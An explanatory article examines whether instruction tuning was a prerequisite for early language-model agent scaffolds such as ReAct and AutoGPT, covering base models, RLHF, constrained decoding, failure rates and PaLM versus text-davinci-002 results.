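# Instruction tuning as a prerequisite for language-model agent scaffolds

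## Base models, instruction tuning and agent scaffolds

An agent scaffold is a program that calls a language model in a loop so that the model can act. The program sends the model a prompt, carries out the action the model writes in reply, such as a web search, and sends back the result so that the model can write the next action. ReAct, a 2022 prompting method, and AutoGPT, a 2023 open-source program, made the idea widely known.

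Neither scaffold changed the underlying model, which a company had already trained. The dispute about early agents concerns how that model was trained. Every language model is first trained to predict text. Developers then usually add instruction tuning, further training that makes the model carry out requests stated in words. On one view, the scaffolds of 2022 and 2023 worked only because of instruction tuning, and without it agents would have come later or not at all.

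### What a base model does with a request

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens it computes a probability for each possible next token. During pre-training, developers adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ so that the token that really came next, in a very large collection of text, gets a higher probability. They minimise

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

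where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. To generate text, a program picks a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A base model has had this training and no other.

This objective gives a request no special standing. Suppose someone types "Book me a flight to Oslo". On the web, that sentence might well stand in a list of sample phrases for a voice assistant, and a base model may continue accordingly:

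> Book me a hotel in Bergen. Find me a table for two on Friday. What's the weather in Tromsø?

Given a request to book a flight, a base model may continue the text as a forum post by someone complaining that his mother expects him to arrange her travel. An instruction-tuned model treats the request as a task. It asks for the date or, if it has access to a flight search, writes a query.

Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). A user who asked GPT-3, a base model OpenAI released in 2020, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old might get text about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang instead. He said the model was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage".

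### Few-shot and zero-shot prompting

A user can still get useful work from a base model by writing the prompt so that the desired answer is the most likely continuation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well this works with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, without fine-tuning. Zero-shot prompts contained only a description of the task, and one-shot prompts added one worked example. Few-shot prompts contained as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100, followed by the new case for the model to complete.

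On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The gap between these conditions often grew with model size.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) interprets few-shot prompting as turning a task into pattern completion, which suits a base model. It also reports that RLHF, a form of instruction tuning, particularly improves zero-shot ability. A scaffold can likewise either show the model worked examples of an agent in action or only describe what the agent should do. Scaffolds that only describe the behavior probably depend more on instruction tuning.

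### Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF

Instruction tuning covers two procedures. OpenAI's InstructGPT project used both in sequence, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good answers. Ouyang and colleagues collected about 13,000 prompts. Some came from OpenAI's customers, and contractors wrote others because people seldom submitted instruction-like prompts to the ordinary GPT-3 models. About 40 contractors then wrote the answers they would want to see, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations for 16 passes through the data.

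RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts from the SFT model and replaces imitation with a score:

1. The model writes between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a contractor ranks them.
2. The researchers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. For each pair in which the contractor preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, training lowers the loss $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. This step used 33,000 prompts.
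3. The model answers fresh prompts (31,000 of them), the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifts the model towards answers that score well.

In the third step the model maximises the expected value of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ the probability under the SFT model. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets its size. Without some such penalty the model can drift into answers that please the reward model and nobody else. The final InstructGPT models also trained on some of the original pre-training text during this step, since RLHF alone had lowered their scores on several public benchmarks.

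Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prefix to put it into an instruction-following mode. That prefix came from a contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a good one, so the comparison is between RLHF and a fairly modest effort at prompting. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone ranked between the prompted GPT-3 and the full RLHF procedure. All these judgements concern single replies, and a model that writes better replies is not necessarily better at a twenty-step task.

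In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI suggested that instruction tuning "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. It reasoned that fine-tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training, too little to teach the model much that was new. If this is right, the abilities an agent draws on were largely present in the base model, but it remains unclear whether a scaffold's prompt could have brought them out without tuning.

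### Tool-use fine-tuning

Neither of the procedures OpenAI used to train InstructGPT taught the model to use tools. Contractors sorted customers' prompts by use. Text generation made up 45.6%, open question answering 12.4% and brainstorming 11.2%, followed by smaller categories such as chat, rewriting and summarising. No category covers searching the web, running code or calling another program, though 3.5% of the prompts were classed as "other".

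Tool-use fine-tuning fills that gap. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) divides it by training signal. In the supervised kind, developers train a model on examples with correctly placed tool calls, so that it learns both how to write a call and when to make one. Toolformer (2023) produced such examples by inserting calls into its own training text. In the reward-driven kind, the model works through tasks with real tools, and reinforcement learning strengthens the choices that led to success. The mathematics resembles that of SFT and RLHF, but the training examples include calls that a program executes and the results that come back, and the reward can come from the outcome of the task rather than from human preferences.

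Hu and colleagues place the supervised work mainly in 2023 and 2024 and the reward-driven work from 2024 onwards. They expect production systems to combine both with prompting, so the agents of 2026 are poor evidence about what an untuned model can do. In their account, researchers in 2022 and 2023 got "frozen" models to use tools by prompting alone. A frozen model is one that the scaffold's builder did not train any further, so it could be either a base model or one that OpenAI had instruction-tuned the year before.

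### The scaffold loop

In its simplest form a scaffold needs no more than a page of code. For the flight to Oslo it would run as follows:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the task, a list of the available tools, the format for calling them and perhaps some worked examples.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, which continues the text with a line such as `search_flights(to="Oslo", date="12 May")`.
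3. A parser, which is ordinary code that looks for a fixed pattern, picks out the tool's name and the arguments.
4. The scaffold runs the tool and receives, say, a list of three flights.
5. It appends the model's line and the list of flights to the prompt, and goes back to step 2. The loop ends when the model writes an agreed finishing phrase or when the scaffold reaches its limit on steps.

This accumulated text is the trajectory, the full record of one attempt. ReAct adds a line of reasoning, or "thought", before each action, so its trajectories repeat the sequence of thought, action and observation.

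The model only writes text and has no contact with the airline. If it writes a paragraph about Norway at step 2 instead of an action, the parser finds nothing to execute and the loop stalls. A base model may also write the action and then make up the list of flights, because a result comes next in a finished trajectory. Scaffolds guard against this by cutting off the model's output where the real result belongs.

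### OpenAI's GPT-3 models

Much of the evidence on early scaffolds comes from experiments with OpenAI's models of 2020 to 2022, whose names invite confusion.

| Model | Training after pre-training |
|---|---|
| davinci | None: the original GPT-3 base model |
| text-davinci-002 | Supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that people had rated highly |
| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning with PPO against a reward model |
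| davinci-002 | None: a later base model that replaced davinci |

OpenAI's documentation page *davinci-002* states that the company's GPT base models "are not trained with instruction following" and that davinci-002 replaces the older davinci and curie. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes the two tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and refers readers to OpenAI's model index for details. Scale, a data-labelling firm, was in a position to know because it supplied the human feedback for text-davinci-003. Its article shortens the models' names to "davinci-002" and "davinci-003", so a reader who meets "davinci-002" in an older text has to check whether it means the base model or text-davinci-002.

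Many people at first thought text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. A LessWrong discussion, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, corrected this after OpenAI published a description of its methods. OpenAI called the procedure FeedME, and the model outputs in its training data were those that contractors had rated seven out of seven. Human ratings therefore affected text-davinci-002 only by determining which outputs it learned to imitate. A scaffold that works with text-davinci-002 does not need reinforcement learning, but it may still need instruction tuning.

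Scale had the two tuned models label 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 got 91.6% right and text-davinci-003 got 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews. With no examples, text-davinci-003 scored more than 30% higher than text-davinci-002 and about as well as the older model did with examples. The test is small, and Scale had a commercial interest in the newer model, but the result fits the expectation that reinforcement learning helps most when the prompt only describes the task. At the launch in November 2022, Leike said that text-davinci-003 got higher ratings from people "without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model (quoted in The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, 2022).

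Another weakness of comparing davinci with the two tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, is that better pre-training may explain part of any improvement. OpenAI later classed both tuned models as GPT-3.5, a newer generation than davinci.

### Why the question is asked

RLHF for language models came largely from people working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their creators intend. Paul Christiano, one of its main architects, told TIME that he had long been trying to understand what a plausible solution to alignment would look like, and that RLHF stood out as a natural early step. OpenAI's Alignment team developed InstructGPT. When OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its customers in January 2022, it described this as the first use of its alignment research in its product.

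If agents needed instruction tuning, then researchers trying to make AI safer may have hastened the arrival of systems that act on their own. Critics of that research can weigh this drawback against whatever safety it produced. But alignment research sped up agents only if nobody else would have developed the necessary tuning as soon. Two 2021 projects, FLAN and T0, had already fine-tuned language models on instructions using academic datasets, and OpenAI had customers who wanted a model that did as they asked.

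## What a scaffold demands of a model, and what "prerequisite" can mean

Instruction tuning is one of several ways to make a model's output usable by a scaffold. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, define the agent's choice at each step formally. Given the task and everything that has happened so far, the agent picks an action

$$a_t \in (\mathcal{D}\times\mathcal{U}) \cup \{\mathrm{Finish}(y)\},$$

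where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of tools, $\mathcal{U}$ the set of possible arguments, and $\mathrm{Finish}(y)$ ends the run with the answer $y$. A language model can write any text at all, and most of that text is not in this set. Even a permitted action may be useless for the task. In the flight-booking example, the model can go wrong in six ways:

| Demand | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| Write output the parser can read | "I would look for flights on 12 May" in place of a call to the search tool |
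| Take up a task from its description | More requests of the same kind, as on a list of sample phrases |
| Stop after an action | A search call followed by three made-up flights |
| Hold the goal over many steps | A long comparison of Oslo hotels, and no flight |
| Change course after an error | The same misspelt airport, searched for again and again |
| Declare the task finished | A second ticket, bought after the first booking went through |

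Xu and colleagues report that "vanilla" pre-trained and general-purpose models often do poorly on format, argument values and long-range planning. They do not separate base models from instruction-tuned ones, so it is unclear from their report how much instruction tuning reduces these problems.

### Output the parser can read

LangChain, an open-source library for building agents, contains a short implementation of ReAct. Its parser checks the last line of the model's output, which must start with "Action:" followed by a tool's name and an argument in square brackets, such as `Search[Oslo]`. If the brackets are missing, the program stops with an error. If the whole line is missing, the code adds "Action:" to the end of the text, which makes a tool call the natural continuation.

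Worked examples help a base model in the same way. When the prompt contains several trajectories with "Action:" lines at regular intervals, the most likely next line is another "Action:" line. Instruction tuning does not guarantee correct formatting either. *MASLab* (2025) found that format errors caused many of an instruction-tuned Qwen model's failures.

A scaffold can also retry when a model's output is unusable. AutoGPT required commands in JSON, a data format with strict rules for brackets and quotation marks. When the model's JSON was invalid, AutoGPT's *json_fix_llm.py* could send it back to a model for repair. The repair is itself a task stated in words, so this method probably helps an instruction-tuned model more than a base model. A scaffold could instead rerun the original prompt, which doesn't require the model to follow a repair instruction.

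A well-formed call may still name a tool that does not exist. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, traced this error in small models to naming habits from pre-training. They had each model propose 32 names for a tool based on its description, then gave the tool the name with the most near-identical variants among the other candidates. Invented tool names fell by 80% without further training.

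### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding rules out malformed actions altogether. It leaves the model's parameters alone and changes how the program picks tokens. The model's next-token probabilities come from scores, or logits, $z_v$, one for each token $v$. A grammar, meaning a set of formal rules for well-formed output, determines the set $M_t$ of tokens that may come next. As *XGrammar* (2024) describes, the program sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity. Their probability becomes zero, and the permitted tokens keep their relative probabilities:

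$$p'(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u\in M_t} e^{z_u}}\ \text{ if } v\in M_t, \qquad p'(v)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose an action must begin with `search_flights` or `finish`, each a single token. A base model gives "I" a probability of 70%, `search_flights` 6% and `finish` 2%, with the rest spread over other words. Masking every token except the two permitted ones raises `search_flights` to 75% and `finish` to 25%. At the next position the grammar permits only an opening bracket, and it continues to restrict each token until the end of the call.

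The program must track its place in the pattern. For simple patterns it can use a finite-state machine, which *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) defines by a set of states, an alphabet, a transition rule, a start state and a set of accepting states. Each character moves the machine to a new state. A token is legal if the machine can follow all its characters and could still reach an accepting state afterwards. The output may end only when the machine is in an accepting state.

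*Decode-Time Grammars* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that fine-tuning and prompting make an invalid token less likely, whereas a mask makes it impossible. The mask guarantees only valid syntax. Nearly any text is legal after an opening quotation mark, so a model can keep writing in the destination field and never close it. An ordinary grammar also accepts invented names. In one of the paper's tests, all 90 database queries were well-formed but asked for a column that the database did not have. The paper's method narrows the grammar during generation to names that exist at that point. It raised the share of database queries that returned the right result from 76% to 100%, and it slowed generation by about 17% on average across the paper's tests. A scaffold can restrict tool names to its own list in the same way.

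In the flight example, however, the mask forced a model that was about to write something else to produce a search call, which is valid but may be pointless. *Thinking Before Constraining* cites several studies in which hard constraints lowered performance on some tasks. A ReAct-style scaffold can reduce the damage by masking only the action line and leaving the thought unconstrained.

Builders of early scaffolds could in principle have used masking, which *Thinking Before Constraining* traces to work from 2019, and its finite-state version to 2023. But masking requires control over how the program picks tokens, which a company selling access to its model over the internet may not give.

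### Taking up a task from its description

AutoGPT's prompt gave the model a role, a list of goals and a list of constraints in ordinary sentences, as the forum post *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt* shows. A base model has not been trained specifically to treat such a text as a task to carry out.

Worked examples are the main substitute for instruction tuning. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) puts between one and six human-written trajectories in the prompt, each showing a task of the same kind from start to finish. For ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, Yao and colleagues annotated three trajectories for each of six types of task. This works when the builder knows the type of task in advance. They also note that complex tasks with many possible actions need more demonstrations, which can easily exceed the model's input limit.

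Of the six demands, the need to take on an arbitrary task from its description is the strongest argument for instruction tuning. A program that accepts any goal a user types cannot include matching examples for every goal. Its builder could show the model a few unrelated tasks and hope it picks up the general pattern of request and execution. OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 a prefix of roughly this kind, which narrowed InstructGPT's lead on single replies but did not close it.

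### Stopping after an action

Scaffolds usually use a stop sequence, a string that ends generation as soon as it appears in the output, to keep the model from making up the tool's reply. LangChain's ReAct code uses a line break followed by "Observation:", the label that introduces each result. The model only has to reproduce this label from the prompt, and need not recognise that it should wait for the result.

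Stop sequences can fail for mundane reasons. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) reports that Llama 3 models in a LangChain agent kept generating text past the stop sequence "Observation", probably because of how they split text into tokens. Mixtral did not. Without retraining any model, the developers added a version of the prompt with the label "Response" and had the program choose the stop sequence to suit the model.

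### Holding the goal and changing course

Instruction-tuned models still have trouble with long tasks. All the agents tested in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tended to drift from their assigned goal over long runs under pressure, and the drift was linked to a growing tendency to match patterns as the context got longer. A follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), placed newer models in a simulated hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit. They mostly held to the goal, but often drifted when given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted.

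A scaffold can do some of this work. It can repeat the goal in every prompt, or use worked examples in which the agent writes down what is left to do. When Yao and colleagues removed the thoughts from their ALFWorld examples, the model failed to break goals into parts or lost track of the state of the game.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe a program that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves, using a separate model call for each move. Each call received only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, so no model had to remember anything. But the researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and few real tasks come with either.

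Recovering from errors is harder to engineer, because the model must first detect that something went wrong. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) tests this by showing an agent that its last action changed nothing. The agent scores zero if it continues as though the action had worked. Yao and colleagues saw a related failure in ReAct, where the model got stuck in a loop, repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. They suspected that this was partly caused by always choosing the most probable token.

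Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's past mistakes affect its later steps in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that mapped five-letter words to numbers. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. They then edited the history so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even those with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show this effect.

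Sinha and colleagues suggest that such training may make a model less likely to continue patterns in its context. Qwen3-235B-Instruct was one of the affected models, so ordinary instruction tuning had not fixed the problem.

Some remedies need no training. Yao and colleagues' worked examples for question answering included thoughts such as "maybe I can search/look up x instead", which gave the model a recovery to imitate. A program can detect a repeated action and sample a different one. It can also return an error message. *Your prompt needs a feedback loop* reports that a model told of its mistake would usually correct it. With a base model, the message may backfire because it leaves one more mistake in the text the model is continuing. Discarding the failed attempt avoids this. A person can also watch the run and edit the model's thoughts, as Yao and colleagues demonstrated, although each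 correction makes the agent less autonomous.

### Declaring the task finished

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) distinguishes a "termination miss", in which the agent keeps reasoning or calling tools after giving its final answer, from "premature termination", in which it stops before meeting the requirements. Both errors persist in recent models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) attributed 12.4% of the classified failures in the agent runs it examined to not recognising that the task was complete, and 6.2% to stopping too early.

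In ReAct, the model finishes by taking an action, `finish[answer]`, which the worked examples demonstrate. Yao and colleagues also capped the number of steps, at seven for one set of questions and five for another. When a run reached the cap without an answer, one version of their system switched to a different prompting method. The cap did little harm, since fewer than 1% of the runs that ended in a correct answer under the seven-step cap used all seven steps. For some tasks, ordinary code can decide when to stop, for instance once an airline has confirmed the booking. For an open-ended goal such as "research the market for running shoes", no such test exists, so the model or a person has to decide.

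### How failures compound

A long run multiplies small failure rates. Suppose that each step yields a readable action with probability $p$, and that the steps are independent, so that a failure at one does not change the odds at another. A run of $n$ steps then stays readable throughout with probability $p^n$. For a 50-step run,

$$0.99^{50}\approx 0.61, \qquad 0.95^{50}\approx 0.08.$$

Sinha and colleagues solve the formula for the length at which a run succeeds with probability $s$, which is $\ln s/\ln p$. When $s$ is one half, that length is about 14 steps for a model that is right on 95% of steps and about 69 for one that is right on 99%. A modest improvement from tuning can therefore turn an agent that nearly always fails into one that often succeeds.

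So can a retry. If the scaffold allows one further attempt at each step, and the two attempts are also independent, a step fails only when both do. At $p=0.95$ this happens with probability $0.05^2=0.0025$, and

$$(1-0.0025)^{50}\approx 0.88.$$

A second retry raises the figure above 99%. Format failures therefore need not stop an agent, even one built on a fairly unreliable model.

Retries help less when the attempts are not independent. The developer with the feedback loop had an agent program that acted out scenes from *Macbeth*, and for one scene the model "reliably" called a nonexistent command named "Ross". Running the same prompt again does little to fix an error like that. If half of the 5% of failures come from steps at which the model fails every time, a 50-step run with one retry per step has a 27% chance of staying readable, compared with 88% if the attempts were independent.

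Meyerson and colleagues' evidence on whether errors are independent is mixed. In two runs over 10,000 sampled moves, their chosen model, gpt-4.1-mini, got no move wrong in both runs. In the full million-move run, double errors were more common than independence would predict, particularly with a parser that tried to repair badly formatted answers. Those answers often came with confused reasoning, so discarding them worked better than repairing them.

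Retries also need something to trigger them. A parser notices a missing bracket, but it has no objection to a flight on the wrong day. Meyerson and colleagues dealt with wrong moves by voting: the program kept sampling until one move was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the right move has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

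With $k=3$, the correct move wins 99.9% of votes if the model picks it 90% of the time, but only 23% if the model picks it 40% of the time, so voting makes poor judgement worse. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, and two sensible plans for a trip to Oslo may have no steps in common. Software can largely remove format failures, but not bad decisions.

### Four senses of "prerequisite"

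Someone who calls instruction tuning a prerequisite for agents may mean that no model without it could run a scaffold, whatever the prompt. A single base model that completes tasks in a scaffold refutes this. The only difficulty is establishing that the model was not trained on instructions, since developers may mix them into the later stages of pre-training.

A more modest claim is that nobody could have built a useful agent without instruction tuning, given the models, prompt lengths and know-how of 2022 and 2023. Only experiments with models from that period test this directly. A base model from 2026 that runs a scaffold well may do so because of better pre-training. Even a laboratory demonstration from 2022 may not refute the claim, since the agent may fall short of what users would have called useful.

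Instruction tuning may also have improved agents' performance. To measure this, researchers would run the same model in the same scaffold before and after tuning. Each version should have a prompt that suits it, since a prompt without worked examples puts the base model at a disadvantage. A positive result would not show that tuning is necessary, because faster hardware also improves agents without being a prerequisite for them.

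In the last sense, instruction tuning is a prerequisite if agents would have come later without it. No experiment can settle this, because it is a claim about what people would otherwise have done. The relevant evidence is historical and includes which other groups were working on similar methods, when they published, and what their customers wanted.

Whether scaffolds needed instruction tuning is a separate question from how much delay the work on it prevented. Instruction tuning could have been strictly necessary even if no single group's work on it made a difference, because a competitor would have finished the same thing a month later. It could also have been dispensable in principle and still have saved years of work on prompts and parsers.

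### The argument in five premises

The claim that alignment research hastened agents combines several of these senses. Its steps are:

1. Scaffolds needed models that act on written instructions.
2. Base models of the time could not do so well enough.
3. Only instruction tuning and tool-use fine-tuning supplied what was missing.
4. That tuning came substantially from alignment research.
5. No one would soon have built an equivalent for product reasons.

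Therefore alignment research brought agents forward.

Premise 1 is more plausible for AutoGPT, whose users typed in their own goals, than for a scaffold that supplies worked examples of the task. If premises 2 and 3 are both true, instruction tuning was necessary in practice at the time. Stop sequences, masks and retries cast doubt on premise 3, although they meet some of the six demands much better than others. Premise 4 is about credit, and the word "substantially" in it allows for a shared origin.

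Premise 5 turns on the word "soon". Let $T$ be the date at which useful agents appeared, and let $T_1, T_2, \dots$ be the dates at which they would have appeared by other routes: tuning by a company with no interest in alignment, cleverer prompting of base models, or better pre-training. If alignment research supplied the route actually taken, it brought agents forward by

$$\min(T_1, T_2, \dots) - T.$$

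The size of the effect depends on how long the quickest alternative would have taken. "Only" in premise 3 is therefore stronger than necessary, since the conclusion would still hold if the other routes had taken much longer. For the same reason, showing that a base model could eventually have run an agent does not refute the conclusion unless it could have done so at about the same time.

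## ReAct worked on a model without instruction tuning

The argument's second premise is that base models of the time could not act on written instructions well enough. ReAct is the most direct test of this from 2022, because Yao and colleagues ran their main experiments on a base model, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. With the best of six prompts, PaLM won 71% of the games in a simulated household. But the prompts contained worked examples of the same type of task, and later researchers have argued that these examples accounted for most of the performance.

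### Thoughts, actions and observations

At each step $t$ an agent receives an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action. It bases the choice on the context $c_t$, which holds all the observations and actions so far. Ordinarily the action comes from a set $\mathcal{A}$ of things the agent can do in its environment, such as searching for a page. ReAct enlarges this set to

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L},$$

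where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all possible texts. An action $\hat a_t$ from $\mathcal{L}$ is a thought. It changes nothing in the environment and brings back no observation. Its only effect is on the context, which becomes $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat a_t)$, so that the model reads its own thought before choosing the next action. A thought can split a goal into parts, pick out a fact from a search result, or note that a search has failed.

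Because $\mathcal{L}$ is unlimited, an agent could hardly learn from scratch which thoughts are useful. Yao and colleagues therefore wanted a model with strong expectations about language from pre-training. Their question-answering examples put a thought before every action. For games and shopping, which can take many more actions, they included only occasional thoughts in the examples and left their timing to the model.

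To answer questions, the model had three actions:

- `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that name, or five similar page names if there is no such page.
- `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like a browser's find function.
- `finish[answer]` ends the run and submits the answer.

Good retrieval software could find passages far more easily, but Yao and colleagues kept the tool weak so that the model would have to reason about what to look for.

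One of their trajectories works out the elevation range of the area into which the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends. An orogeny is an episode of mountain building. In shortened form, the trajectory runs:

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the orogeny, find the area its eastern sector reaches, then find that area's elevation | `Search[Colorado orogeny]` | It was an episode of mountain building in and around Colorado |
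| 2 | This does not mention the eastern sector | `Lookup[eastern sector]` | The eastern sector extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | Find the elevation range of the High Plains | `Search[High Plains]` | The name can refer to two different regions |
| 4 | The page on the United States is the right one | `Search[High Plains (United States)]` | The plains rise from around 1,800 to 7,000 ft |
| 5 | That range is the answer | `Finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]` | |

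A person wrote the thoughts and actions in this trajectory, which is one of six at the start of every HotpotQA prompt. PaLM had to continue the text after a new question. The example shows most of what a model must do in a scaffold, including following the format, recovering from an unhelpful search (step 4) and deciding to stop.

### PaLM's training

According to the PaLM paper, as quoted in *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (2023), the model was trained on 780 billion tokens of filtered web pages, books, Wikipedia, news articles, source code and social media conversations. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, lists its training task as language modelling, or predicting text. Google presented an instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, as a separate model. Yao and colleagues used PaLM without updating its weights in their main experiments. They suggested that a rival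 model might have done better because it had been tuned to follow human instructions, which makes sense as an explanation only if PaLM had not been tuned that way.

PaLM's training text, like that of any model trained on the web, must have included many requests followed by answers, on forums for example. Training on such text does not amount to instruction tuning, so PaLM counts as a base model. A scaffold that works on PaLM therefore refutes the strictest version of the claim, that no model could run a scaffold without instruction tuning.

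Few people could have built on this result directly, because Google had not made PaLM openly accessible. Yao and colleagues released code for OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which was instruction-tuned, so that others could reproduce ReAct. People outside Google who tried ReAct in 2022 therefore probably used mostly tuned models, even though the method had not needed them.

### Results on four tasks

Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with prompts made by deleting parts of the same trajectories. The action-only prompt leaves out the thoughts. The chain-of-thought prompt keeps them but leaves out the actions and observations, so the model must answer from memory. Except in the last column, the scores below are PaLM-540B's, in per cent.

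| Task | ReAct | Actions only | Chain of thought | System trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (exact match) | 27.4 | 25.7 | 29.4 | 67.5 |
| Fever (accuracy) | 60.9 | 58.9 | 56.3 | 89.5 |
| ALFWorld (games won, best of six prompts) | 71 | 45 | – | 37 |
| WebShop (correct purchases) | 40.0 | 30.1 | – | 29.1 |

HotpotQA contains questions that require at least two Wikipedia passages to answer, and Fever contains claims that Wikipedia may support, refute or leave open. On HotpotQA, PaLM scored 28.7% with a plain prompt that had neither reasoning nor searches, slightly more than with ReAct.

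The researchers read 200 trajectories to find out why. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. Bad reasoning, which includes getting stuck in a loop, caused 47% of ReAct's failures and 16% of chain of thought's. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. Since the two methods failed in different ways, combining them helped. When ReAct ran out of steps, the program could fall back on a majority vote among 21 chain-of-thought answers. This raised the HotpotQA score to 35.1%, about half that of the best system trained for the task.

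ALFWorld is a better test of an agent, because the model cannot answer from memory. It has to find objects in a simulated house, which may have more than 50 locations, and carry out tasks with them, such as heating an apple. Even an expert program may need more than 50 steps to finish a task. With two worked examples in its prompt, PaLM won far more games than BUTLER, an agent trained on 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task.

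The 71% is somewhat inflated because Yao and colleagues chose the best of six prompts for each task type using the same 134 games that they report. They made the six prompts by pairing three annotated trajectories in every order. The average over the six was 57% and the worst was 48%. A builder who has only one prompt should expect a result near the average. But even the worst ReAct prompt did slightly better than the best action-only prompt. With the best prompt, PaLM won 92% of the games that required moving one object and 41% of those that required moving two.

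In WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million real products, the agent gets a shopping request, such as one for a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140. The prompt had one worked example. Even without thoughts, PaLM did as well as a model trained on 1,012 human shopping sessions, and with thoughts it did clearly better. Expert humans bought a fully suitable product 59.6% of the time.

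These are respectable research results for 2022, but few customers would accept a shopping assistant that gets three purchases in five wrong. The results are consistent with the more modest claim that agents could work before better-trained models arrived but weren't useful until then.

### The comparison with text-davinci-002

Yao and colleagues also ran ReAct on text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned by supervised fine-tuning. It beat PaLM on both tasks they tried. On 500 HotpotQA questions, text-davinci-002 scored 30.8% and PaLM scored 29.4%, compared with PaLM's 27.4% in the main experiment. On the 134 ALFWorld games, text-davinci-002 won 78.4% and PaLM won 70.9%. Yao and colleagues wrote that text-davinci-002 did better "possibly because it is finetuned with human instruction following".

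The differences are small in absolute terms: seven questions on HotpotQA, and 105 games to 95 on ALFWorld. A simple test treats the two sets of games as independent samples and divides the gap by the standard error expected if the models were equally good. For ALFWorld, with a pooled success rate of 0.746,

$$z = \frac{0.784-0.709}{\sqrt{0.746\times 0.254\times\left(\frac{1}{134}+\frac{1}{134}\right)}} \approx 1.4.$$

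Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 16% of the time. For HotpotQA, $z$ is about 0.5, and they would show a gap at least that large 63% of the time. Neither gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

This test is conservative in that it ignores the fact that both models played the same games. A paired test, which counts only the games where one model won and the other lost, could be more sensitive. A ten-game lead would be significant if there were 20 or fewer such games, but Yao and colleagues do not report the number. They also used the prompts that had worked best for PaLM, which probably lowered text-davinci-002's score, so its true lead may be larger than the measured one.

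Even if the lead is real, instruction tuning may not have caused it, because the two models came from different companies and differed in architecture and pre-training data. If tuning did add seven or eight points, that would make it helpful to ReAct but not required, since PaLM won most games without it.

### Planners before ReAct

Before ReAct, researchers had already tried having language models choose actions, using models both with and without instruction tuning. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, from early 2022, prompted GPT-3 and Codex, an OpenAI model for code, to write plans for household tasks (recounted in *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022). A second, smaller language model then matched each step to the closest action the agent could perform. Neither the original GPT-3 nor Codex had instruction tuning. The system planned as if every step would succeed, so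 it was not a full agent loop.

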